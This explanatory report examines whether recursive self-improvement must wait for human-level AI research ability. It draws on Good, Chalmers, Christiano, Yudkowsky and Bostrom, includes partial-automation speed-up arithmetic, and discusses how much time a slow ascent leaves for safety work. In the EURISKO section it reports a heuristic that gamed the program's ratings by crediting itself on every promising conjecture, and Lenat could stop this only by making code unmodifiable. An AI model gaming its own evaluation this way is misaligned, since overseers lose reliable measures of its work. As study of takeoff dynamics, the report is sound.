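# Must recursive self-improvement wait for human-level AI? The threshold argument, the slow ascent and the time left for safety work

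## What recursive self-improvement is, and why human level seemed to matter

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. An AI system might find a cheaper way to train its successor, write the software that the successor runs on, or design faster chips for both. The process counts as recursive only if the improved system is also better at improving AI than its predecessor was; otherwise it stops after one step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, to cover cases in which humans still do almost all of the work as well as cases in which AI does all of it, and gains that fizzle out as well as gains that compound. This broad definition is useful because it leaves the question of how far the process goes to be settled by evidence.

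The loop might produce an intelligence explosion, a period in which it drives AI capability up much faster than human researchers alone could. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than twenty researchers from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, gives a rough scale: advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less.

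Human-level AI usually means a system that matches a capable person across most intellectual work. Human-level research ability is a narrower standard that matters more for this subject. It means being able to do the whole job of a skilled human AI researcher, including choosing what to study. A system could have that ability and still be bad at other work, such as writing poetry. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or longer. The climb up to human level is a separate period, which could be slow even if takeoff is fast.

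### The argument from ultraintelligence

The link between human level and an intelligence explosion owes most to Irving John Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
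2. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human designer of machines.
3. Human designers built the ultraintelligent machine. A designer far better than they are could therefore build a better machine still.
4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the first step and the conclusion but left much of the middle to the reader. As Ord notes, even the repetition is only implicit. The argument is weakest at step 3, because a machine can be better than the people who designed it even if no better machine is possible, or none that it could find with reasonable effort. Good had seen this problem, and in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling somewhere below gifted humans, though he thought this unlikely.

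Even if every step holds, Good has shown only that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an explosion, not that one is necessary. The four steps don't address a machine that is worse than people at design overall but does parts of it faster or more cheaply. They also don't address a machine that designs brilliantly and does little else, even though step 1 singles out design and the later steps use no other ability.

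In the 1965 paper, Good expected people and machines working in very close partnership to achieve the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine existed. His example was chess, where the machine is faster and more accurate and the human has more imagination, though he added that much of this imagination is routine to a master. He thought that what such partnerships achieved by about 1980 would probably attract large grants for further development. That would be a kind of feedback loop that works through funding instead of design and doesn't need a human-level machine.

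### Where the threshold came from

The idea that nothing much happens below human level has other roots. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. Two years earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had described a critical size for machines that build other machines. He said the building process degenerates below this size but can become explosive above it, with each machine producing others more complex than itself. The passage, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a history of early ideas about AI risk, does not put the critical size at human intelligence. But the later argument has the same structure, with decay below a threshold and runaway growth above it.

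Good also considered cost. He reports B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine capable of only ordinary intellectual work would not pay for itself, but argued that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for perhaps double the cost.

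In his 1962 essay, Good gives an even steeper version, starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to the baby Newton, or better, would cost only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point, science would advance far faster than it ever had.

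In this picture, machines below human level are poor value as designers, and the range of human ability is so narrow that progress crosses it almost at once. Human level would then matter a great deal. But these are guesses about costs, and neither follows from the argument about ultraintelligence. Good's guesses about dates turned out to be wrong. He guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in his 1965 paper he called arrival before the end of the century "more probable than not".

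### Three events that can lie years apart

Good imagined that the first useful machine designer would already be better than people, so he had no need to separate three things that would all happen at about the same time. With weaker systems in use, they happen at different times.

The first step, AI contributing to AI research, has already happened. Ord gives small early examples: in 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 others used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. The contributions have since grown. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But AI can contribute to AI research without coming close to causing an intelligence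 explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have always powered better tools for designing chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion, though AI might differ because of how much of the work on its successors it comes to do.

No publicly known AI can do all of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, found in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies publish no systematic figures on how much of their research AI does. Full automation would let a company add researchers by copying software instead of hiring people. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading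 developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. This increase in numbers is probably the best modern reason to think human level is special. It differs from Good's reason because it would apply even if the machines were no cleverer than the people they replaced. However, millions of copies would not make progress a thousand times faster, because they might duplicate one another's work and would all have to wait for the same chips.

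The loop is self-sustaining if each round of improvement brings about the next, without progress dying away, while staff and computing power stay fixed. Both are held fixed because AI companies add more of them every year, which would improve AI even if it contributed nothing to its own development. Full automation does not guarantee a self-sustaining loop, because the feedback may be too weak. If good ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a fully automated laboratory could achieve a little less each year. An explosion may not require full automation either. Chan and colleagues cite modelling work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set one off even though some tasks stay hard to automate. As of September 2026, they judged that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the required level but that newer systems were probably getting close.

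Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for all these events. Someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that AI writes much of the code, while someone who says that it cannot begin before human level may be thinking of a loop that needs no outside help. Both could be right. The narrower claim worth testing is that, although AI below human level helps with AI research, improving it does not speed up the arrival of better AI.

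### What AI research consists of

Whether it feeds back depends partly on which parts of the work AI takes over. To see what those parts are, suppose a company wants its next language model to be better at mathematics.

Researchers first choose a question. They might ask whether more worked proofs in the training data would make a model better at mathematics, whether a different way of rewarding correct answers would help, or whether they should work on something other than mathematics this month. They then design an experiment, such as training several small models that differ only in their share of proofs, and decide in advance what would count as an improvement. They write and debug the code that prepares the data, trains the models and records the results. The experiment runs on specialised chips that other teams also want. A small model may take hours to train, but according to Chan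 and colleagues, a full-scale training run at the frontier can take three months or more.

Finally, someone judges the result. Suppose the model with the most proofs scores two points higher than the others. That might be luck, or some of the test questions might have slipped into the training data. The gain might also vanish in a model a hundred times larger. This is a serious worry in practice, because experiments on small models may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, although researchers have had some success extrapolating from very small ones. They then use that judgment to choose the next question, and the cycle starts again.

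Real AI research also includes writing training data, building practice environments for models to learn in, and managing people. But the five tasks (choosing questions, designing experiments, writing code, running it on scarce computing power, and judging results) are enough to show why "AI does half of the research" can mean very different things. If AI only makes coding nearly instant, the company can run more experiments until its chips are fully busy, after which faster coding helps little. If AI instead gets better at choosing questions, the same chips yield more discoveries. Partial automation, in which AI does some of the tasks and humans do the rest, can therefore bring a large or a small research speed-up. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI's help than without it.

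A better chip design needs years of manufacturing and construction before anyone can use it, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on developing its successor almost immediately. So Chan and colleagues, like most recent writers on the subject, concentrate on improvements in software.

### What a capability index measures

Telling whether AI's help is speeding up AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. There is no agreed definition of intelligence, so AI researchers, as Ord describes, use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the fraction a system solves. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%.

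A capability index joins many benchmarks into a single score per model. A common method estimates an ability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark at the same time, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores actually observed. In a simple version the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should solve half of it.

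In an invented example with *a* = 1, an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 4. An old model of ability 0 scores 50% on the easy test and about 2% on the hard one. A new model of ability 5 scores over 99% and 73%. Neither test alone is very useful for comparing the two models, because the old model scores near 0% on the hard test and the new model scores near 100% on the easy one. A model of ability 2, released between them, scores 88% and 12%. Both scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to show how much the tests differ in difficulty.

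The units of such an index are arbitrary, so a rise of ten points does not mean ten per cent more intelligence. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which lean towards tasks with checkable answers and barely measure skill at choosing a research question. More chips, more staff and help from AI can all raise the score. It would be expected to rise faster if the loop were strengthening, but a faster rise could have other causes.

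### The two questions

Good (1959) raised both of this report's main questions in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture he gave at IBM. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came somewhere near a critical size. The first question is whether there is such a threshold for recursive self-improvement, and whether it lies at human-level research ability. The threshold view holds that recursive self-improvement cannot begin until AI has that ability, while the gradual view holds that it begins with weaker systems and strengthens over time.

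The second question is what would change if reaching that level took years. Good did not find the critical size reassuring, because if it was real, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He hoped that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. A slow ascent, meaning an approach to human-level research ability that takes years and passes through usable weaker systems, looks like the longer transition he wanted. How much time it leaves for safety work depends on the answer to the first question, because weaker systems that are useful enough to give warning may also be useful enough to shorten the ascent.

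## The case that self-improvement must wait for human-level researchers

The threshold view is easiest to believe about a system that is worse than a good researcher at everything a researcher does. A company that already employs good researchers would seem to have no use for such a system in its laboratory. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Designing better AI is among the hardest intellectual work that people do.
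2. Skilled people already do this work, and there are enough of them to find whatever a less able researcher could find.
3. A system that is worse than these people at every part of the work therefore finds nothing that they would miss.
4. So AI progress runs at the same pace with the system as without it.
5. Improving the system changes nothing as long as it stays worse at every part.
6. So recursive self-improvement cannot begin until AI matches skilled researchers.

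The wait would be long because designing AI is difficult. If it were as easy as adding up figures, machines would have overtaken people at it decades ago. The third premise is plausible in simple cases. When a company wants its next model to be better at mathematics, a weak system might suggest training on more worked proofs, but the researchers will already have thought of that.

Premise 5 makes this an argument about recursion. All the progress would come from people until the system caught up with the researchers, even if a company doubled the system's ability and then doubled it again.

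### Where writers assume the threshold

Many accounts of the intelligence explosion start at human level. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) defines the explosion as a chain of events in which "human-comparable" AI leads fairly rapidly to AI far beyond humanity as a whole. This definition excludes a feedback loop among weaker systems, however strong the loop is, but it leaves open whether AI feeds back into AI research before AI reaches human level.

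A well-known calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has the same starting point. In 1996 he supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI of human ability does the designing, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. The speed-up starts at human equivalence because the calculation leaves out any design work by weaker machines.

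Newman's essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, from the time of GPT-4, retells the usual story, in which people eventually build an AI "slightly better than us at AI design", which designs a better one, and so on. Like Good's argument, the story gives no reason why a system slightly worse than us could not start such a chain.

Newman then adds his own argument, which does support the threshold. If a shortage of junior-level coding were holding AI back, he reasons, the leading companies would hire more junior coders. They had not, so he expected coding assistants to raise research productivity only modestly, too little to set off a feedback loop. This is a good argument because it relies on how companies behave rather than on a theory of intelligence. But Newman was guessing as an outsider who, he says, knew nobody at the leading laboratories. He also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya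 Cotra, who had heard from several machine learning researchers that delegating simple tasks to language models already made them meaningfully more productive.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines into a step-by-step argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it, there will be AI, AI will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. By "soon" he means within decades, though he thinks years would not be unreasonable for the last step.

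Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ does not require recursion, because people can improve the method that produced the AI. If they made it by machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, which should produce a more intelligent system. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents have no obvious way to use it to produce more intelligent children.

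The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the ability to build better machines. Let *G*(*x*) be how much of some ability a system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the most of that ability that *x* could give to a system it creates. The chain can start if

*G*′(*x*) > *G*(*x*)

which means that *x* can build something better than itself. It continues if each proportional gain in *G* brings at least an equal proportional gain in *G*′, an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose that the first system is 10% better than its creators. Each generation is then at least 10% better than the one before, and after 49 generations the ability has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chain levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thought that diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural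 obstacle to an explosion.

Chalmers himself points out that neither condition mentions human beings. A system far below human level overall would start the same chain if it could build something significantly better than itself. He starts with people because they are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and it was not obvious to him that less intelligent systems would have it. The lack of examples is a reasonable point, but it is weak support for a threshold, because people had not built anything more intelligent than themselves either when he wrote. He also considers that humans may fall short of the takeoff point, in which case human-level AI would not be enough. His proof is therefore compatible with a threshold below, at or above human level.

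He comes closest to discussing partial automation when he considers extended minds, people whose thinking relies partly on the technology around them. He counts these as AI+ if they are intelligent enough, and he thinks they could begin an explosion by finding further ways to enhance themselves. A researcher with an AI assistant could then start such an explosion, even if the assistant alone were far below human level.

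One of his examples does support a threshold. He defends the proportionality thesis by noting that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. If ability works like this, a system a little below the best researchers might be useless as a designer. But the example compares people who each work alone and from scratch, and an average person who worked for Turing could have contributed something.

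### Programs that ran out of steam

The history of AI provided some evidence for the threshold view. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that many AI researchers and cognitive scientists thought it was a mistake to believe that a machine could go on improving itself without limit, and called this mistake the bootstrap fallacy. They thought so because, for decades, learning programs that were supposed to improve themselves had stalled at disappointingly low levels.

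The best-known examples are two programs by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. AM, which appeared in 1976, started with elementary set theory and a stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting concepts. It arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes, then stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown blamed the stall on AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. To remedy this, Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could also work on its own heuristics.

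Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the EURISKO program had its greatest success in a war game. Players designed fleets under some 200 pages of rules, making about 50 choices for each of up to 100 ships. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 huge ships, each with one enormous gun, and the game's designers had calculated that roughly this kind of fleet was best. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won, and a very different EURISKO fleet won the following year under changed rules. The program had spent 1,300 hours computing on the problem. Lenat went through its output about every 12 hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

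The program was much worse at improving itself. Lenat had stored its control code in a form it could alter, but its alterations always produced bugs, partly because it didn't know enough about programming. It occasionally improved other parts of its code, for instance by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one, but most such changes were useless or harmful. In mathematics, it produced 200 interesting concepts in about 500 hours of running. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

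EURISKO also had trouble judging its own results. The journalist George Johnson recounted that each concept was labeled with its creator's name, which was always Lenat's at first but increasingly that of the heuristic that had produced it. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of every promising conjecture. Lenat could stop this only by making a small part of the code impossible for the program to change.

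Lenat's explanation for the disappointing results in mathematics is close to the argument for a threshold. He suggested that great minds had worked on elementary mathematics for so long that a program using shallow methods would find little new. He advised builders of discovery programs to avoid well-explored fields until machines could match human breadth of insight. But he recommended new fields for the same programs, because a machine does not tire and nobody has yet made the easy discoveries. In three-dimensional chip design, then a very young field, EURISKO came up with a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. So a program far below human level can find things that people miss, if people have not looked hard. AI research today has features of both kinds of field, since thousands of skilled people work on it but every new type of model raises questions that nobody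 has studied.

After reimplementing parts of both programs at MIT, Haase (1987) gave a different explanation of why AM stalled in *Discovery Systems*. AM had reached numbers through a heuristic that replaced every element of a list with the same token, so that any list of five things became the same list of five tokens. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them. But the heuristic could handle only a few kinds of difference between lists, which its author had fixed in advance, and a list of identical tokens had no structure left for it to use, so it worked only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program must produce concepts that it can feed back into its own method of discovery. If he was right, a better design could have kept AM going without making it more intelligent overall. This remedy was unproven, because he was still building CYRANO, the program that would test it.

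On either explanation, the record shows only that some small programs stalled far below human level. Nobody had built anything between EURISKO and a skilled researcher, so the record can't show where in that range the stalling would end. The record is also partly out of date. Hall wrote in 2007 that automatic programming had largely disappeared as a research field, but AI now writes most of the code that Anthropic approves. A program that can't write working code can't improve itself by writing code, and this obstacle has largely gone.

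### Hall's own threshold

Hall described the bootstrap fallacy but did not accept it. He asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. Besides the record of failed programs, the case against it included three arguments. Chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. Individual humans learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, with no runaway improvement. Any system that learns fast must start with strong assumptions about what it will meet, and these limit what it can learn.

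He found his answer in the scientific community. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and can get stuck in one way of thinking. But science as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, because its members start from different assumptions and some turn out to be right. Anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build a community of them, so human-level ability would be enough for unlimited improvement.

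Hall then did argue for a threshold, saying that ordinary human ability might not be enough. He suggested that the average mind may lie just below universality. About 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and he estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. A faster machine with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. He concluded that unlimited feedback will be possible only once there is a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists.

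The IQ figures are poor evidence for this. At best they indicate what a person needs to make a career in science, and Hall notes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. His conclusion is also only about unlimited feedback. It does not rule out a weaker feedback loop in which less able systems speed up AI research for a while or by a limited amount, and the threshold view has to rule that out too.

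One of his forecasts has held up poorly. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, with programmers coming later, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI. The forecast matters here because it placed the skill most useful for self-improvement late in AI's development, but AI became useful for programming early.

### When the conditions fail

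The threshold argument holds only if the system is worse than people at every part of AI research and human labour is not scarce.

A system that is worse than people at most of the work but better at one task, as EURISKO was at searching through fleet designs, may find things that researchers would miss or free them to do something else. Newman roughly estimates that when AI reaches human level at half of the tasks in AI research, people can move to the other half, which is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. At 90% of the tasks, it is like having ten times as many. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the work that AI takes over. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that researchers are equally good at the remaining tasks and that there are enough chips for the additional experiments.

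Part of the threshold argument still holds. If coding takes up 30% of researchers' time at a laboratory and an AI system takes over all of it, output rises by at most 43%, by the same formula. A later system that codes faster would add nothing, because coding no longer takes up anyone's time. Feedback would stop until some system could take over another task. A gap in AI's abilities can therefore limit how far the loop goes, but this is a much weaker claim than that the loop cannot begin.

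Scarce labour is another problem for the argument. If researchers have useful work that nobody has time to do, an assistant that is worse than them at everything may still help. Newman tries to rule this out with the point about junior coders. But a company stops hiring when another coder would be worth less than their pay and the senior colleagues' time they would take up. That shows that more coding isn't worth its current price, which a cheap AI system lowers.

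Newman cites an estimate that personnel make up only 18% of the cost of training a leading model. If a company could spend all of that on hardware instead, its hardware budget would grow by only about 22%. To have a large effect, cheap labour would therefore have to do work that nobody was doing before, not just replace existing staff.

A very weak system can be useless even when labour is scarce. Suppose a job takes a researcher 60 minutes and checking an AI system's attempt takes 20. If one attempt in four is usable, delegating the job saves 15 minutes of work on average but adds 20 minutes of checking, so the researcher is better off working alone. If half the attempts are usable, delegating saves 30 minutes for the same 20 minutes of checking. The break-even point is a success rate of one in three. Below it, improving the system brings no benefit, as the threshold view predicts. But one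 in three is far below what a company would expect of a skilled person, and the break-even point varies with how long each job's results take to check.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI is a program that people build to understand and rewrite its own code. It might be strong at AI design and weak at nearly everything else. It would write a successor that was better at the same work, and general intelligence could come later as a product of this process. There would still be a sharp threshold for starting self-improvement, but it would be human-level research ability, which AI could reach well before it matched people in general.

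This is a better version of the threshold view, because its premises concern only how good a system is at AI design. Chalmers's proof can be changed in the same way, by letting the ability *G* be programming instead of intelligence. He adds that an explosion in programming ability might not bring comparable gains in science or in solving social problems. But a program that was poor at science could still be good at designing programs that were better at it.

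A seed AI may need to be almost as broad as a human researcher. When Lenat explained why machines should avoid well-explored fields, he mentioned human breadth of vision and the many sources from which people draw analogies. Choosing a good research question may depend on much of that breadth. If it does, the threshold for self-improvement would lie close to the threshold for human-level AI.

Modern AI also makes it harder to build the program Yudkowsky imagined, which could read its own code, find the flaws and quickly correct them. A neural network's abilities lie mostly in billions of learned numbers, which are very hard to improve by direct editing. A seed AI today would more likely improve the training code and data and then train a successor, which is much slower than editing a program.

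The threshold could be narrowed further, just as it was narrowed from general intelligence to research ability. Research ability is made up of several tasks, and AI can reach human level at some of them years before others. A seed AI doesn't need to write poetry, because poetry plays no part in designing AI. By the same reasoning, a system that only writes code doesn't need to be able to choose research questions, as long as people choose them.

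## The case that it begins earlier and builds by degrees

AI research consists of many tasks, some much easier for machines than others. On the gradual view, a company automates the easy tasks first, so its research goes a little faster. Its next system then arrives a little sooner and can take over a few more tasks. Recursive self-improvement begins with the first of these steps, while people still do most of the work, and it strengthens as their share shrinks.

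AI systems that are worse than human researchers can still contribute because they are cheap, fast and numerous. A model that writes passable code in a minute can produce hundreds of versions of a data filter overnight, and an automatic test can pick out the best one. No researcher would spend the month it would take to do this by hand. Researchers also have more time for work only they can do, such as choosing the next question.

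### Mediocre before great

The best-known argument for the gradual view comes from *Takeoff speeds*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky later went through the essay section by section in a written discussion, which quotes its main passages alongside his objections (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

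Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition covers the climb to human level as well as what follows, so a slow takeoff in his sense can include a slow ascent. He stressed that a slow takeoff would mean more change early on, because AI would already be transforming the world before anyone had built an extremely powerful system.

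Christiano argues that the mediocre version should come first because people build AI to be useful. Suppose some general ability to learn and reason lets a system improve itself. If that ability is very valuable, developers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. The ability will then first appear in a system that is still weak overall. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but denied that it implies anything about timing. Once the weak system exists, its developers might give it a hundred times the computing power and soon have something far stronger.

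Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have nearly all the biological machinery of the human brain, yet far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could change very quickly while the traits under selection changed slowly. He expects usefulness to rise more steadily in AI because developers do select for it. Yudkowsky still takes the example as proof that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, and thinks AI developers might come across such a change too.

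Jumps of this kind are rare in the history of technology. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research project AI Impacts says it has seen no argument that justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considers the question open. But AI has had such jumps. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which broke the trend in how well machines played Go while adding little to existing AI techniques.

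Yudkowsky objects that even if Christiano is right about the order, "before" might mean five days before rather than five years. This is his best point, because we can't infer the length of the interval from the order of events.

Five days is now clearly too short for the early stages. Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, already existed when the two men had their discussion in 2021, and five years later no publicly known AI can do all of AI research. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that Codex was not even mediocre at self-improvement. He is concerned with the interval that starts with a system that can almost keep the loop going by itself, and nobody has observed that interval yet.

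### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave a name to the point at which a system's own work on improving itself outweighs everyone else's. He called it the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book by the researcher Katja Grace, summarises the model behind it:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

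Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. The crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system rather than from people. Bostrom expected the crossover some time after human level, and he expected the recursive loop to start at the crossover.

His equation allows an earlier start. Suppose that 100 units of effort go into a system, which supplies 10 of them itself. If the system becomes twice as good at this work, the total rises to 110 units, so progress is 10% faster. The same doubling makes progress 50% faster at the crossover, where the system supplies 50 units, and 90% faster when it supplies 90. The feedback strengthens steadily as the system's share of the work grows, with no jump at the halfway point.

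Feedback well below the crossover can still be very weak. Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's staff use it too, so the improvement helps them make the next improvement. But if they spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save only 0.05% of their time. Even an instant search engine would save them no more than 0.5%. If Google's products did nearly everything for its staff, from organising their thoughts to driving them to work, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff almost 10% more productive.

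Grace found it hard to imagine a project that supplies most of its own inputs. An AI company buys its chips and electricity from others, so its systems could do all of its research and still depend on the rest of the world. This is a reason to distinguish the crossover from full automation of research.

On the gradual view, weaker systems use up some of the easy gains before AI reaches human level, which leaves fewer to produce a jump from there. Bostrom expected rapid progress from that point partly because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and become much better. A commenter on the guide asked why the system would not have done so before reaching human level. Current practice supports this objection, since developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text long before the models can do all of a researcher's job.

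If the feedback strengthens by degrees, people may not notice when it becomes important. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that the automation of AI research probably won't happen in one recognisable event. He thought that in an important sense it was already happening, almost entirely out of public view. He compared the public to a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and can tell only that both are very fast. He also thought automated research might change the nature of AI and not just its pace.

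### What partial automation does to speed

If AI does a share *f* of a project's work in negligible time and for negligible money, and people must do the rest, the same team finishes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. This multiplier for partial automation is the limiting case of Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it speeds up. In the limiting case, that part takes no time. The multiplier shows that acceleration can start early, though most of it arrives late. The table gives the speedup for a project that needs 100 hours of researchers' time without AI.

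| Share of the work automated | Hours left for people, out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 25% | 75 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

AI starts to speed up research long before it can fully automate it. A system that can do only a quarter of the work, and cannot choose what to study next, already makes research a third faster. This is the gradualists' main reply to the threshold view, because faster research brings the next system sooner.

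Yet most of the acceleration comes with the last few per cent. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed of research, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from ten times the normal speed to a hundred times. In a project that takes 100 hours, each percentage point automated saves one hour, but that hour is a much larger share of the remaining time when only ten hours are left.

Progress that starts gradually can still become fast. Suppose going from no automation of research to 50%, from 50% to 90%, and from 90% to 99% would each take two years at the human pace. If research speed stays constant within each stage at its starting level, the first stage takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes about ten weeks. The last stage might be much harder, because people would probably automate the easiest tasks first, but it would have to be ten times as hard as the first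 to take as long.

A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argued during a 2008 debate there that computers were already helping to design the next generation of computers and doing more of the work each time. He thought one of the few dramatic changes still to come was the moment when humans stopped taking part and let the process run at something like full speed.

Tom Davidson, who models the economics of AI, expects a similar shape across the whole economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden drops but is dangerously steep.

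### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that AI does its share of the work almost instantly, that experiments never wait for computing power, and that people can move freely to whatever tasks remain. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real laboratory.

Computing power can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers work for 60 and then wait 40 for experiments to finish. If AI automates half of the researchers' work, the project takes 70 days, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If AI automates all of it, the project still takes 40 days, a speed-up of only 2.5 times. The speed-up could be larger if AI chose more informative experiments, so that fewer were needed, but it could also be smaller because the AI systems run on chips that the experiments need.

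Checking has a similar effect. If checking AI's work on a task takes people 10% of the time the task used to take, the speed-up at 50% automation falls from 2 to 1.8. At 99% automation it falls from 100 to about 9. Further automation can't raise the speed-up above 10 until AI systems can check their own work or people learn to trust it.

In both examples, the limit removes most of the late acceleration but much less of the early. The claim that AI below human level speeds up research is therefore more secure than the claim that the process ends in steep acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts only the first claim, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to fast takeoff.

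The assumption about whether people can switch to other work matters from the beginning. A laboratory might have 50 people who write code and 50 who choose questions and judge results, with just enough of each to keep the other group busy. If AI takes over all the coding and the coders can do the other work equally well, the laboratory doubles its output. If only half of them can, output rises by 50%. If none can, output does not rise, because the people who choose and judge were already working at full capacity. Over a few years the laboratory could hire different people, but good judges of research are scarce.

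*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Technologik, argues that when AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit its speed. By the formula, such a laboratory could never work more than 20 times as fast, however quick its AI became. The essay lists taste, creativity and bureaucracy among the things that might remain. It also raises the possibility that AI might find new ways of doing research that avoid such bottlenecks, much as Indian drug companies in the 1990s got around Western research costs by inventing far cheaper manufacturing processes. But the companies needed years of trial and adaptation to do this.

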